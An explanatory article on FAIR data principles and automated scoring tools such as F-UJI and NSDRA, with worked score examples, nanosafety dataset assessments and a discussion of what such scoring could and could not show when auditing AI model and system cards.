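# Automated FAIR scoring of safety datasets as a model for auditing AI documentation

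## What are FAIR scores, model cards and system cards?

People who publish an AI model or a dataset usually publish a description with it, so that others can judge whether it suits their purpose and what risks it carries. Funding agencies, journals, companies and regulators would like to know which of these descriptions are good, but there are far more than people can read. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets, listed 3,192,960 models on its *Models* page in late October 2026. The number of public datasets rose from 711,000 to one million between January and August 2026, according to *Open Models Are Becoming Infrastructure, Not Just Alternatives* by the analyst firm theCUBE Research. One person spending ten minutes on each model's page, and working 2,000 hours a year, would need about 266 years to read them all.

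Hugging Face (2026) reported in *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* that the 200 most downloaded models account for 49.6% of all downloads, while about half of all models have fewer than 200 downloads each. A small team could read the pages for the top 200 models, but could not read the rest or keep up as developers edit them. Yet a hospital may have built one of the obscure models into a product.

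This has led to interest in having a program check the documentation. Such programs already exist for research data. They start from a dataset's landing page, the public web page its identifier leads to, and run a list of small tests on what they find there. The share of tests the dataset passes, usually reported as a percentage, is its FAIR score.

### The FAIR principles

FAIR stands for Findable, Accessible, Interoperable and Reusable. The principles grew out of a 2014 workshop in Leiden, and *The FAIR Guiding Principles for scientific data management and stewardship* (Wilkinson, Dumontier and colleagues, 2016) was their first formal publication. Its motivating example is a biologist who has measured gene activity in an unusual pathogen and wants comparable data from other laboratories. Finding out where such data were published, in what format and under what licence can take weeks or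 months of specialist work. Wilkinson and colleagues blamed this on how little care people take when they store data, rather than on missing technology.

The FAIR principles also emphasise use by machines, which set them apart from most similar efforts. A person can work out what a dataset is from the layout of a web page or a stray note, but cannot do so for thousands of datasets. A program can handle thousands if somebody has stated explicitly what a person would have guessed. Metadata records these details as structured information about a resource, such as its title, licence, authors and variables.

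GO FAIR's *FAIR Principles*, a page from an initiative that promotes them, breaks the four words into fifteen numbered requirements. In outline:

- **Findable** data have a unique and lasting identifier, rich metadata and an entry in a searchable index. SciLifeLab's *FAIR principles*, a guide for researchers, compares this to searching for a book in a library. A book with no catalogue entry is as good as lost, even if it is somewhere in the building.
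- **Accessible** data come with a standard way to retrieve them, including a login where one is necessary, and the metadata remain available even after the data have gone. A patient's medical file is accessible in this sense if the hospital keeps it locked away but tells everyone who may ask for it and how.
- **Interoperable** data use shared formats and vocabularies, so that a program can combine them with other data. A calendar invitation that any phone can open is interoperable; a photograph of a handwritten invitation is not, although it gives the same date.
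- **Reusable** data carry a clear licence, a record of where they came from and enough description for a stranger to use them properly. An unlabelled tub in the freezer may hold perfectly good soup, but nobody who finds it can be sure.

FAIR data need not be open. In *Cloudy, increasingly FAIR*, Mons, Neylon and colleagues (2017) explained the A as "Accessible under well defined conditions" and named privacy, national security and competitiveness as legitimate reasons to withhold data. A set of hazardous chemistry questions could therefore be highly FAIR even if its owners release it only to vetted laboratories, as long as the metadata are public and the rules for access are clear.

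The FAIR principles require accurate descriptions of data, but the data itself can be FAIR without being accurate. The first requirement under Reusable is for "accurate and relevant attributes", while GO FAIR leaves data quality out of the principles' scope and treats reliability as dependent on the intended use. A badly run survey with an honest and thorough description can be entirely FAIR.

FAIR does not refer to fairness between social groups, which is what machine-learning researchers usually mean by "fairness". A collection of face photographs from only one ethnic group could satisfy every FAIR requirement. In its *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance*, the Global Indigenous Data Alliance criticises FAIR and similar principles for concentrating on what makes data easy to share while "ignoring power differentials and historical contexts".

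### From principles to maturity indicators

The 2016 FAIR principles do not specify a technology. Wilkinson and colleagues stated that the principles come before any choice of implementation and are not a standard, and Mons and colleagues repeated this a year later because people kept calling them one. The principles are deliberately open so that an archaeologist and a protein chemist can follow them in different ways. This openness also makes them hard to test, since "rich metadata" could mean five fields or fifty.

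By 2019 some data providers were describing themselves as "already FAIR", and nobody could check. Wilkinson, Dumontier and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating FAIR maturity through a scalable, automated, community-governed framework*, described two attempts to make such claims checkable. The first was a set of 14 metrics, which they turned into a questionnaire for the owners or users of 11 biotechnology resources. Respondents misunderstood the questions, the format encouraged overly simple answers, and the answers were hard to validate. A questionnaire also records what a data owner intends or believes, which can differ from what a program finds when it visits the page.

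The second attempt replaced the metrics with maturity indicators. A maturity indicator is a measurable test of whether a resource meets one FAIR principle or sub-principle. Its written specification states the principle, why the feature matters, exactly what to check, and what counts as success or failure. For instance, one indicator requires the metadata to contain a link to a licence. A program receives only the identifier of the metadata record, looks for the link, and returns a pass or a fail. Anyone who repeats the check should get the same result unless the page has changed. Assessment tools such as F-UJI automate checks of this kind.

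Such precise tests cover only part of the FAIR principles. Wilkinson and colleagues published fifteen starter indicators, and only one, the licence link, falls under Reusable. They reasonably argued that a tomography scan and a piece of museum pottery need different histories, so they left provenance and community standards to specialists in each field. No starter indicator tests whether the descriptions are accurate, although the principles include accuracy. Wilkinson and colleagues cautioned, "Passing all of these tests does not indicate that 'you are FAIR'!" They added that a score has no intrinsic value and should mainly help data owners decide which improvements are worth the cost.

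### The documents that describe AI systems

Researchers have been adapting FAIR to AI models as well as datasets since at least 2022 (Huerta, Blaiszik and colleagues, *FAIR for AI*). However, AI developers have their own kinds of documents, which developed separately and for other reasons.

The model card is the best known of the three. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* as a one- to two-page record to accompany a trained model. They were responding to failures like commercial face recognition that worked worse on darker-skinned women, which came to light only after the products were in use. Their template has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that may affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. Developers are meant to report results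 separately for each group, so a model card, unlike a FAIR score, is partly about fairness in the ordinary sense.

Mitchell and colleagues intended model cards for many kinds of readers. A software developer might use a card to design a product around the model's weaknesses, a policymaker to learn how the system can fail, and a person harmed by the model to seek a remedy. Their template does not require companies to reveal proprietary training techniques, and they acknowledge that details of the training data may be impossible to provide. An empty section is therefore not always a fault, so counting filled sections can be a misleading measure of a card's quality.

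A dataset card, or data card, is the equivalent document for a dataset. It describes where the data came from, how people collected them, whom they represent and what ethical problems they raise. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) lists both the dataset's creators and its eventual users as the intended audience. A reviewer who reads only the model card will miss some facts that bear on the model's behaviour but belong in the dataset's documentation, such as who labelled the training examples and under what instructions.

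System cards came later than model cards and are much longer, sometimes more than a hundred pages. A system card covers an AI product as released, including the model and safeguards such as filters and monitoring, and reports the safety tests that the developer ran. Some companies use the title "model card" for what others would call a system card, so a program that searches by title alone can easily misfile a document.

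An evaluation report covers only how somebody tested a model for a particular ability or failing, and what they found. An AI bill of materials, or AIBOM, is a machine-readable inventory of a model's components, data, licences and documentation. The idea comes from manufacturing, where a bill of materials lists every part in a product. Because an AIBOM consists of fields, a program can score its completeness by counting how many of the expected fields are filled in.

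| Document | Who writes it | Who reads it | What they decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | The model's developer, or whoever uploads a modified copy | Software developers, buyers, policymakers, people whom the model affects | Whether the model suits a given use |
| Dataset card | The dataset's creators | People who train or test models | Whether to use the data, and for what |
| System card | The company that releases the system | Regulators, business customers, outside researchers | Whether the safeguards justify release or adoption |
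| Evaluation report | The developer's own testers or an outside evaluator | The developer's managers, regulators, other evaluators | Whether a model needs more safeguards or should stay unreleased |
| AIBOM | The model's supplier, often with software that fills in the fields | Security, legal and purchasing staff | Whether a component may enter a product, and which products a newly found flaw affects |

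In nearly every row, the writer has a stake in the reader's decision. The main exception is an outside evaluator, who still usually depends on the developer for access to the model.

### Five properties a reviewer may want

Documentation can be good in several ways, and a check for one may reveal nothing about another. Suppose a chat model has weights anyone can download, and the "Safety" section of its model card contains only one sentence: "We tested the model for dangerous chemistry knowledge."

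The most basic property is existence, which means that the link on the model's page leads to a card containing the sentence. A reviewer might instead find a dead link, or a card for last year's version of the model with no safety section.

Readability here means readability by a machine. FAIR Cookbook's *FAIRshake tool*, a tutorial on FAIR assessment, gives the example of a citation on a landing page that any person would notice at once, but that a program might miss if it expects a formal identifier or a labelled field. A program could miss the chemistry sentence in the same way if it looks for a field called "hazard tests" and the developer wrote a paragraph. A language model can read the paragraph, which removes much of the difficulty, but it may misinterpret the wording. Readability also comes in degrees. A program might recognise that the card has a safety section but be unable to tell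 which test the sentence refers to.

Coverage measures which expected topics a card mentions. A reviewer with a checklist of topics (cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and so on) can tick the chemical weapons box because the card mentions them, and could do the same if the developer had tested nothing. *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for programs that write model and data cards, defines completeness in the same way, by counting how many of the fields filled in a reference card are also filled in the new card. It treats faithfulness to the sources separately and reports a trade-off between the two.

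It is harder to check whether the sentence is true. However well the card is written, a reviewer cannot tell from it whether anyone ran the test, or whether they ran it on this model rather than an earlier version that the developer has since retrained. The reviewer needs evidence from outside the card, such as the test logs, a conversation with the testers or a fresh run of the same test. Very little testing would also be enough to make the sentence arguably true, such as asking the model twenty school-level chemistry questions one afternoon, a few of which touched on poisons.

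The last of the five is adequacy, which is whether the evidence is good enough for the decision at hand, and it is the only one that changes with the reader. The bare sentence may be more than enough for an accounting firm that wants the model to sort invoices, but it is close to useless for the developer deciding whether to publish the weights, which nobody can recall afterwards. That decision requires the questions themselves and the model's results on them, a comparison with what a novice could find through an ordinary web search, and an account of how hard the testers tried to get past the model's refusals. It also helps to know what result would have stopped the release, and whether the developer set that threshold before seeing the model's answers.

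## How does a tool turn a dataset's web page into a FAIR score?

F-UJI is a free web service that scores research datasets on how well they follow the FAIR principles. Devaraju and Huber (2021) developed it for the European project FAIRsFAIR and described it in *An automated solution for measuring the progress toward FAIR research data*. They built it for data repositories, which need to repeat the assessment as their holdings change.

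The user enters the dataset's identifier into F-UJI, usually a web address or a DOI (digital object identifier), which is a permanent reference that redirects to the page's current address. The user can also add the address of the repository's metadata service, if it has one. F-UJI returns a percentage for the dataset, a percentage for each of the four FAIR principles, and a log of the individual tests. The user cannot specify what the data is needed for, so the score is the same for every purpose.

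### How F-UJI gathers metadata

F-UJI collects everything it can find before it runs any tests, in roughly this order:

1. It compares the identifier with the patterns of known schemes, turns it into a web address if necessary, and follows that address to the landing page.
2. It reads the metadata in the landing page's source code. Much of this is usually JSON-LD, a format for putting machine-readable statements into a web page. A JSON-LD block might give the dataset's title, authors and licence, but someone reading the page in a browser does not see it.
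3. It follows typed links, which carry a label stating what is at the other end, such as a fuller metadata record.
4. It uses content negotiation, which means requesting the same address again but asking for structured data instead of a web page. For many dataset DOIs the reply comes from DataCite, an organisation that registers DOIs and keeps a metadata record for each one.
5. It looks up the repository in re3data, a directory of research repositories, to find other services that offer metadata.
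6. If the metadata contain a link to the data files, it downloads some of them and examines their format. Recent versions try up to five files of each type.

F-UJI then merges the metadata it has found into one record and runs the tests on that record. This helps datasets whose landing pages contain little metadata, since DataCite may hold the title, authors and licence even if the page's source code omits them.

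Text on the page does not enter the record unless the page's code labels it, so F-UJI would miss a sentence such as "Anyone may reuse these data if they credit us". It would also miss the data files if the metadata had no link to them, even if the page had a prominent download button.

### The metrics and the formula

Devaraju and Huber broke the FAIR principles down into 17 metrics, each with one or more practical tests. A metric here is much the same as a maturity indicator.

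The software and the metrics have separate version numbers, and both keep changing. FAIRsFAIR's *F-UJI* (2025) is version 3.5.1 of the software, released in October 2025. Since version 3.5.0, the software has used version 0.8 of the metrics by default. FAIRsFAIR (2025) published that major revision in March 2025. It still has 17 metrics, but the set has changed slightly. The table below groups the 17 metrics from the 2021 paper by principle and adds the version 0.8 changes listed in the release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of fuji*.

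| Principle | Metrics in the 2021 paper | Change in version 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | The data have a unique identifier; the identifier is persistent | F-UJI tests whether the identifier redirects, not whether it reaches a working page |
| F2 | The metadata include core elements such as creator, title, date and summary | No test of how the page exposes its metadata |
| F3 | The metadata include the identifier of the data | Checks on the content of the files move to R1 |
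| F4 | Machines can retrieve the metadata | No check for registration in search engines |
| A1 | The metadata state the access level; metadata and data are each available through a standard protocol | Explicit tests of retrieval; separate metrics for protocols and for authentication; no check of the access level against standard vocabularies |
| A2 | The metadata remain if the data disappear (F-UJI does not test this, because it depends on the repository) | None noted |
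| I1 | The metadata use a formal language; they use terms from known vocabularies | None noted |
| I3 | The metadata link the data to related items, such as papers | None noted |
| R1 | The metadata describe the content of the files | No check that details such as file size are correct |
| R1.1 | The metadata include a licence | No check against a list of known licences |
| R1.2 | The metadata include provenance | None noted |
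| R1.3 | The metadata follow a community standard; the files use a suitable format | No use of information from re3data |

Each test is worth a number of points, which a configuration file sets. The score is simply the share of points that the dataset earns:

FAIR score = 100 × points earned ÷ points available

Each of the four principles also gets its own score, calculated as the same kind of fraction. Huber, Mihai and Verburg (2023) published scores for 79 social science datasets in *Practical tests for automated FAIR digital object assessment in disciplinary context*, using version 0.5 of the metrics. Their figures fit a total of 24 points, with 7 for Findable, 3 for Accessible, 4 for Interoperable and 10 for Reusable. One dataset on the website Figshare, for example, scored 100%, 67%, 100% and 50% on the four principles, which is 7 + 2 + 4 + 5 = 18 points out of 24, or 75%. Averaging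 the four percentages equally would also have been reasonable and would have given 79%, so the choice of weights can change a FAIR score by a few percentage points.

F-UJI also gives each metric a maturity level, which is the highest level of any test the dataset passes for that metric. Huber and Devaraju explain in the tool's documentation, *F-UJI (FAIRsFAIR Research Data Object Assessment Service)*, that a dataset that passes a level 3 test but fails a level 2 test still gets level 3. The failed test can therefore show up in the points but not in the maturity level.

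### What four of the tests look for

The identifier tests are the most mechanical. An ordinary web address is unique because two pages cannot share it at the same time. A persistent identifier must match a scheme such as DOI, Handle or ARK, whose operators commit to keeping identifiers working. Earlier versions of F-UJI also required the identifier to lead to a working page. Under version 0.8, it only has to redirect somewhere, which is enough to distinguish a registered DOI from a string that only looks like one. A DOI for a page that no longer exists could pass this test, though the separate retrieval tests should catch the problem.

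F-UJI checks whether the record has an entry in the metadata format's licence field. In JSON-LD, a line such as `"license": "https://creativecommons.org/licenses/by/4.0/"` would pass. The older metrics also compare the entry with the SPDX License List, a public catalogue of standard licences, and allow for small differences in wording. A licence the publisher wrote itself would fail that comparison. Version 0.8 has suspended the comparison, so the same licence would presumably pass now. No version checks whether the publisher had the right to license the data, which is a concern with text copied from the web.

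The access-level test checks whether a dataset's metadata include an access level. A dataset can pass whether it is listed as "restricted" or "public", but it fails if the field is missing, even if anyone can download it. The older metrics require a term from one of several standard vocabularies, while version 0.8 accepts other wording and does not test whether the stated access level is true.

Devaraju and Huber's test of 2,500 datasets, 500 from each of five repositories, showed how much a score can depend on this one field. In the first round, the datasets scored worst on accessibility because the access level was the only accessibility metric then in use and most of the repositories did not state it. When three of the repositories added the information, 60% of the datasets rose to full marks for accessibility, although the data did not have to become any easier to obtain.

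To test provenance, F-UJI checks for fields that record who made the data, when and from what, such as creator, contributors, creation date, version and source. For full credit, it also requires the information in PROV-O or PAV, two vocabularies for recording the history of data. Devaraju and Huber kept to these basics because no finite list of provenance details would suit every discipline. A set of chemistry questions could therefore get partial credit by naming one author and one date, even if a chatbot wrote half the questions and nobody with a chemistry degree reviewed them. Attaching a PDF with a detailed account of the review process would not raise the score.

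### An illustration: deleting the JSON-LD

In an invented example, a small laboratory writes 500 questions about hazardous chemistry for testing chatbots and posts them on its own website as a CSV file, a plain-text table that any spreadsheet program can open. The page has an ordinary web address and no DOI. Its visible text gives the title, authors, date, licence and access conditions, and explains how the chemists wrote the questions. The only machine-readable metadata is a JSON-LD block in the page's source code, which repeats most of this information and adds a link to the file.

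The totals for each principle match version 0.5 of the metrics, but the division of points within each principle is an assumption for this example.

| Metric | Points available | With JSON-LD | Without JSON-LD |
|---|---|---|---|
| F: unique identifier | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| F: persistent identifier | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| F: core description | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| F: identifier of the data | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| F: retrievable by search engines and registries | 2 | 1 | 0 |
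| A: access level | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A: standard protocol for metadata | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A: standard protocol for data | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| I: formal language | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| I: known vocabularies | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| I: links to related items | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| R: description of the files | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| R: licence | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| R: provenance | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| R: community metadata standard | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| R: file format | 1 | 1 | 0 |
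| Total | 24 | 18 | 2 |
| FAIR score | | 75% | 8% |

If the laboratory's web designer then deletes the JSON-LD block, the score falls from 75% to 8%, even though the page looks the same, the download button still works and the questions haven't changed. The dataset even loses credit for its file format. It is still a CSV, but F-UJI can no longer examine the file because it could find it only through the link in the JSON-LD.

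The score would drop less if the dataset had a DOI. Suppose the laboratory had registered one with DataCite, and DataCite's record gave the core description, licence and related paper but not the access level, file details or download link. By the same count, the dataset would score 21 points (88%) with the JSON-LD and 13.5 points (56%) without it. Removing the JSON-LD would still lose the dataset almost a third of the available points, even though the page would look the same to readers.

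When the FAIR Data Innovations Hub first ran F-UJI on AI-READI, a health dataset intended for AI research, the dataset scored 67%, partly because its JSON-LD was incomplete. The tool was useful here because search engines also rely on JSON-LD, and the team could see from the log what to repair. A low score is weak evidence that a dataset is badly documented, though it is a good reason to check the page's code.

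### How the FAIR Evaluator and FAIR-Checker differ

Two other automated tools are in common use. *A comprehensive comparison of automated FAIRness evaluation tools* (Sun, Emonet and Dumontier, 2022) found that the three tools gather information, implement their metrics and calculate scores differently, which is partly why they can give the same dataset different scores.

The FAIR Evaluator runs the maturity indicators that Wilkinson and colleagues designed. The user supplies the identifier of a metadata record and chooses a collection of indicators. Research communities can assemble their own collections. Each test is pass or fail, so a dataset that passes any 9 of 15 tests has passed 60%. The FAIR Evaluator distinguishes the data's identifier from the metadata's. Devaraju and Huber chose not to make this distinction in F-UJI because repositories normally register one DOI that leads to a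 single landing page.

FAIR-Checker, from the French bioinformatics community, takes the address of a web page and turns the statements in the page's code into a graph, which might link the dataset to its author and the author to a university. It then queries the graph to check, for example, whether the page uses terms from vocabularies that biologists have registered. It gives each metric 0, 1 or 2 points, so a partial attempt can earn half the credit. Of the three tools, FAIR-Checker comes closest to testing only the landing page.

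### What F-UJI's developers count as its limits

Huber and Devaraju write that some of their tests, mainly for Interoperable and Reusable, "only inspect the 'surface'" of what they are meant to evaluate. They leave it to people to judge whether metadata are rich, accurate and relevant. The repositories in their pilot study also wanted metrics for data quality and usability.

The release notes for F-UJI version 0.8 on Ecosyste.ms give one of its aims as "Focus on FAIR instead of data and metadata quality or veracity". Earlier versions downloaded the files and compared their actual size and type with those listed in the metadata. The new metrics drop this test, which was modest but was the closest F-UJI came to checking whether a description was true. F-UJI now measures FAIR more faithfully, but it is less useful to an auditor who wants to know whether to believe the documentation.

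A tool can have trouble telling even whether a field has been filled in. Until version 3.4.0, F-UJI sometimes converted an empty field into the word "None" and then gave credit for it as a real entry. The developers warned that fixing this would lower some scores. They also expected some scores to rise in version 3.5.0, because it gave more credit for OpenGraph tags, which social media sites use to make link previews.

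A dataset's score can change even if the dataset doesn't. Huber's presentation *F-UJI FAIR Evaluator* lists several causes, including new metrics, new scoring rules and new software. F-UJI also depends on outside services such as DataCite and re3data, which may fail during a test. Huber's more basic complaint is that there are no standard samples or calibration procedures. No dataset has an agreed score of, say, 60% that could be used to check a FAIR tool, as a one-kilogram weight is used to check scales.

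The score also depends on the choice of metrics. Huber and colleagues rescored their 79 social science datasets with metrics for that discipline, which require particular metadata standards and a Creative Commons licence. Scores were clearly lower, with one dataset falling from 79% to 68%. Some of the missing information existed, but F-UJI could not find it. Huber and colleagues knew of nine metadata services for these datasets, and F-UJI found only the three that the repositories had registered in re3data.

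Their results also suggest that a FAIR score often reflects the repository more than the dataset. All 13 datasets from the University of Edinburgh's repository scored 54.17% with the general metrics and matched on each of the four principles, so the scores cannot help anyone choose between them. The repository's software writes the metadata for every page from the same template, which would explain the match.

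### F-UJI and a decade of biomedical articles

Samuel and Mietchen (2026) used F-UJI on a much larger scale in *How did data sharing evolve in the decade since the FAIR Principles?* They analysed 6,874,176 open-access biomedical articles from 2011 to 2025 and extracted the data availability statements, the short passages where authors explain where to find their data. The share of articles with such a statement rose from about 2% to 68%.

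Samuel and Mietchen also gave each article a data-sharing score from 0 to 10, based mainly on its data availability statement. Naming a repository earned at least 8 points, and "available on request" earned 1. Although statements became more common, the average score fell from 4.55 in 2011 to 3.73 in 2025, largely because many of the new statements were vague or offered the data only on request.

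They found a similar gap in how publishers label these statements for machines. A 2018 recommendation specifies the exact tag to use. Articles with the correct tag had an average data-sharing score of 3.70, slightly below the 4.01 for articles in which only the heading identified the statement. The publisher's production system adds the tag and the authors write the statement, so there is little reason to expect the tag to predict the score. Frontiers used the correct tag for 99% of its statements and PLOS for 0.24%, but this difference is not evidence that PLOS authors rarely share data.

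For the F-UJI part of the study, Samuel and Mietchen took links from the statements and kept those that led to repositories with good or fairly good infrastructure, such as Zenodo, the gene-expression archive GEO and GitHub. They removed duplicates and ran their own copy of F-UJI, with 16 metrics, on the rest. They report about 210,000 assessments, 92% of them for links that begin with "https". The "https" links averaged 30.0% overall, with 32.5% for Findable, 37.2% for Accessible, 20.4% for Interoperable and 28.3% for Reusable. Older "http" links averaged 21.9%. Links that begin with "ftp" averaged 10.9%, probably because they tend to lead to bare lists of files, with no web page to hold metadata.

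An average of 30% is low for repositories that the researchers selected for their infrastructure. Many of the pages may lack machine-readable metadata. GitHub was one of the most common destinations in the statements, and both GitHub datasets in the social science sample scored only 31%. Some links may also have led to a project's home page instead of the dataset's own page.

F-UJI may also have been unable to read some of the pages, since many websites block automated visitors. Samuel and Mietchen retried the failed requests once, but they do not report how many failed the first time, how many never succeeded, or which version of F-UJI they used. Without those details, it is hard to tell how much of the missing 70% is due to the datasets' metadata and how much is due to measurement error.

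## What did automated scoring of safety datasets test?

The published attempts to score safety data for FAIRness concern measurements of how harmful materials are, particularly nanomaterials, rather than collections of prompts that test whether a language model behaves safely, which are also called safety data. A nanomaterial is made of particles or structures so small, usually under 100 nanometres across, that it can affect the body differently from the same substance in bulk.

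In *FAIR assessment of nanosafety data reusability with community standards*, Ammar, Evelo and Willighagen (2024) presented the most specialised of these systems, the NanoSafety Data Reusability Assessment (NSDRA). They built it because toxicologists need details that general FAIR tools do not check for. For instance, studies found that titanium dioxide, a white pigment in many cosmetics, did not pass through the skin to living cells, but mice that inhaled it developed moderate lung inflammation. A dataset that omits the route of exposure is therefore of little use for judging the risk, even if it has a DOI, a clear licence and flawless JSON-LD.

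Gaps like this also affect people outside research. Safety data sheets are meant to tell workers about the hazards of the chemicals they handle. Ammar and colleagues cite an earlier study of sheets from 2010 and 2011, which found that 67% of those sheets gave too little information about the hazards of engineered nanomaterials.

### From 12 reporting standards to 281 indicators

A minimum reporting standard is a list of details that researchers in a field should report about their experiments. Ammar and colleagues searched for nanosafety standards published between 2010 and 2021 and selected 12. Eight came from journal articles, two from EU research projects, and one each from the United Nations and the International Organization for Standardization. Each standard lists between 9 and 37 variables.

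They then wrote a maturity indicator for every variable in every standard, 281 in all. Each has an identifier, its source standard, and an explanation of why the variable matters and how to test for it. All 281 belong to one small part of the FAIR principles, R1.3, which requires data and metadata to meet the standards of their field.

Some of the 281 indicators cover the same facts because the standards overlap. Nearly all the standards include particle size, for example. Ammar and colleagues therefore sorted 119 indicators into 30 generic variables, such as chemical composition, size, dose, length of exposure and number of replicates. The other 162 did not fit any of these groups. Some standards are highly specialised. One yielded 18 indicators for the details needed to interpret a single measurement, the zeta potential, which indicates how strongly particles in a liquid repel each other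 and so whether they are likely to clump.

NSDRA also links the 30 generic variables to five uses of the data, including predicting toxicity and meeting regulatory requirements. None of the 12 standards covers everything needed for all five. Willighagen concluded in *New paper* (2024), a post on his blog chem-bla-ics, that data unusable for one purpose can be FAIR enough for another. F-UJI's scores do not distinguish between purposes.

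### How a ticked box becomes a pass

Few laboratory scientists know how to write JSON-LD, so NSDRA has a web form that writes it for them. The process from form to result is as follows:

1. The researcher chooses one of the 12 standards and enters the dataset's title, identifier, web address and citation.
2. The form shows a box for each variable in the standard, with a link to an explanation. The researcher ticks the boxes for the variables that the dataset reports.
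3. The form produces a block of JSON-LD that lists the ticked variables. The researcher pastes it into the code of a web page about the dataset.
4. Anyone can then enter the page's address into a separate program, the assessor, and choose which indicators to test.
5. The assessor downloads the page, extracts the JSON-LD and looks for each variable. It returns a pass if the variable is listed there and a fail if it is not.

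None of these steps examines the data file. A researcher could write a page that passes every indicator before running the first experiment. A page without JSON-LD fails every indicator, however good the data are. Ammar and colleagues made JSON-LD compulsory so that a program could read any compliant page without human help.

Suppose a laboratory has tested 200 samples of titanium dioxide and a modeller wants to know their zeta potentials. The assessor's result depends only on the middle column of this table:

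| Zeta potential in the data file | Zeta potential in the JSON-LD | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Values for all 200 samples | Listed | Pass |
| Values for 10 of the 200 samples | Listed | Pass |
| No values | Listed | Pass |
| Values for all 200 samples | Not listed | Fail |

The dataset with no values gets a good result despite lacking the property tested (a false pass), while the complete dataset with no listing gets a bad result despite having it (a false fail). The dataset with 10 values is harder to classify because the indicators set no minimum number of values for a variable to count as reported.

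Ammar and colleagues acknowledge that their indicators are "simple yes/no tests" and propose an extra field to record missing values. For each variable, the field would be true if the column in the data file has any gaps and false otherwise. This would distinguish the dataset with 200 values from the one with 10, but it would treat a single gap and 190 gaps alike. The data's owner would also be the one reporting it, unless a program computed it from the file. Ammar and colleagues also propose adding units, which matters because a dose of "10" could be harmless in micrograms and lethal in grams.

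NSDRA does not examine the data itself because Ammar and colleagues designed it to work on any web page, including a personal website, rather than tie it to one repository. They contrast it with a tool by Basei and colleagues for eNanoMapper, a nanosafety database. That tool scores completeness and quality from the templates researchers fill in to enter their data, so it can examine actual entries but works only for data in those templates.

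### The trial on five pages

Ammar and colleagues tested the assessor on five pages from a catalogue of open nanosafety datasets. Each page summarizes a dataset stored on the repository Zenodo. They checked the pages against the 37 indicators in the standard from caLIBRAte, an EU project on managing the risks of nanomaterials.

The team that ran the trial had also added the JSON-LD to the five pages, as part of the same project. The trial therefore showed that the assessor could read the markup and match it to the indicators, which is a reasonable first test of new software. It did not test how well other people would fill in the form or how often a ticked variable would be missing from the file.

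It also did not show how a typical nanosafety dataset would score. A copy of the catalogue in Ecosyste.ms' *Overview of open datasets released by NanoSafety Cluster projects* lists 54 datasets, and only six have a link to an overview page. The others link to general repositories such as Zenodo and Figshare. Figshare already puts JSON-LD in its pages, but a general repository has little reason to list dose or zeta potential there. Most of these datasets would probably fail nearly every indicator until someone annotated them.

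### What general FAIR tests left out

NSDRA's main contribution is that its indicators cover scientific content. Wilkinson and colleagues had left community standards to specialists, some of whom produced NSDRA. F-UJI has a metric for community standards, but a dataset can pass it by using a recognised metadata format, even if the dataset never mentions a dose.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *A Semi-Automated Workflow for FAIR Maturity Indicators in the Life Sciences* (Ammar, Bonaretti and colleagues, 2020), shows the difference. It scored six datasets from six repositories, four on the toxicity of titanium dioxide and two on gene activity in the brain. The workflow began with the keywords that a researcher had typed to find each dataset. The team argued that a researcher who already has a dataset's identifier has usually found the dataset, so a test that starts from the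 identifier skips the hard part.

All six datasets met most of the criteria and scored similarly, but some of the criteria were very easy to meet. The test for rich metadata measured how many of the researcher's keywords appeared in the metadata. All six datasets scored full marks, as expected given that the researcher had found them by searching for those keywords. The test for provenance required only a publication title, the authors' names and one email address, but only two of the six earned any credit. Several results, including those for licences, came from re3data's entry for the repository, so they could not distinguish between datasets in the same repository.

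The 2020 workflow did not test community standards, and its developers treated data analysis as outside the study's scope. They warned that such minimal criteria were not enough to make data useful for risk assessment. NSDRA partly addresses this problem because a missing dose now results in a fail.

A dataset's score also depends on the tool. Nynke Krans and colleagues tried ten FAIR assessment tools on two datasets, one about nanomaterials and one about microplastics. The results varied widely, largely because the tools implemented the FAIR principles differently, and only one tool recommended improvements. In chem-bla-ics' *new* (2022), Willighagen, whose research group contributed to the review, concluded that users cannot easily replace one tool with another and that several do not make clear why a dataset missed a score. NSDRA does better here because an owner who sees a fail for "number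 of replicates" knows exactly which detail is missing from the markup.

### Did more passes mean more usable data?

In 2023 Irini Furxhi, Ammar and colleagues applied NSDRA to 34 datasets and then used some of them to build models that predict toxicity. Willighagen wrote in Rogue Scholar's *Using FAIR to select data for reuse* that one side of the study was whether the level of FAIRness helps this kind of modelling.

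The researchers wrote an overview page for each dataset and annotated it with the NSDRA form. Ecosyste.ms' *Data completeness and reusability assessment for 34 nanosafety datasets* presents the results in a table with a row for each dataset and a column for each of the 30 generic variables. Nearly all the datasets have marks for chemical composition and particle size, but only 18 have a mark for dose. At least 33 have no mark for the number of controls, the number of replicates or the methods of data analysis.

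Those three blank columns may be the most useful finding in the table, because a modeller needs the missing information to judge how far to trust a measurement. Many of the 34 datasets combine results from earlier experiments. The original laboratories may have recorded their controls and replicates, and whoever merged the results into one spreadsheet may have left those details out.

Two datasets have no marks. One accompanies a paper on predicting the solubility of C60 fullerene, a molecule made of 60 carbon atoms. The 30 variables include chemical composition and solubility, but both cells are blank for this dataset. The annotators may have had a technical reason, or they may have overlooked it. Either way, a modeller using the table to find solubility data would miss this dataset.

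The total number of marks would also be a poor guide to a dataset's usefulness. One of the highest totals, 12 out of 30, belongs to a dataset on reproductive toxicity, which earned three of its marks for the number, weight and age of the test animals. Those details don't help someone predict what a nanoparticle does to cells in a dish. A dataset with only seven marks might be more useful for that, if the seven include particle size, dose and length of exposure.

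For the modelling, Furxhi and colleagues merged eight datasets that reported cell viability, a measure of how many cells survive exposure. They trained models to predict viability from properties such as particle size. Their general regression model explained 86% of the variation in the test data, and a model that sorted results into classes was right 92% of the time. However, the models failed to predict the results in a dataset they had not been trained on.

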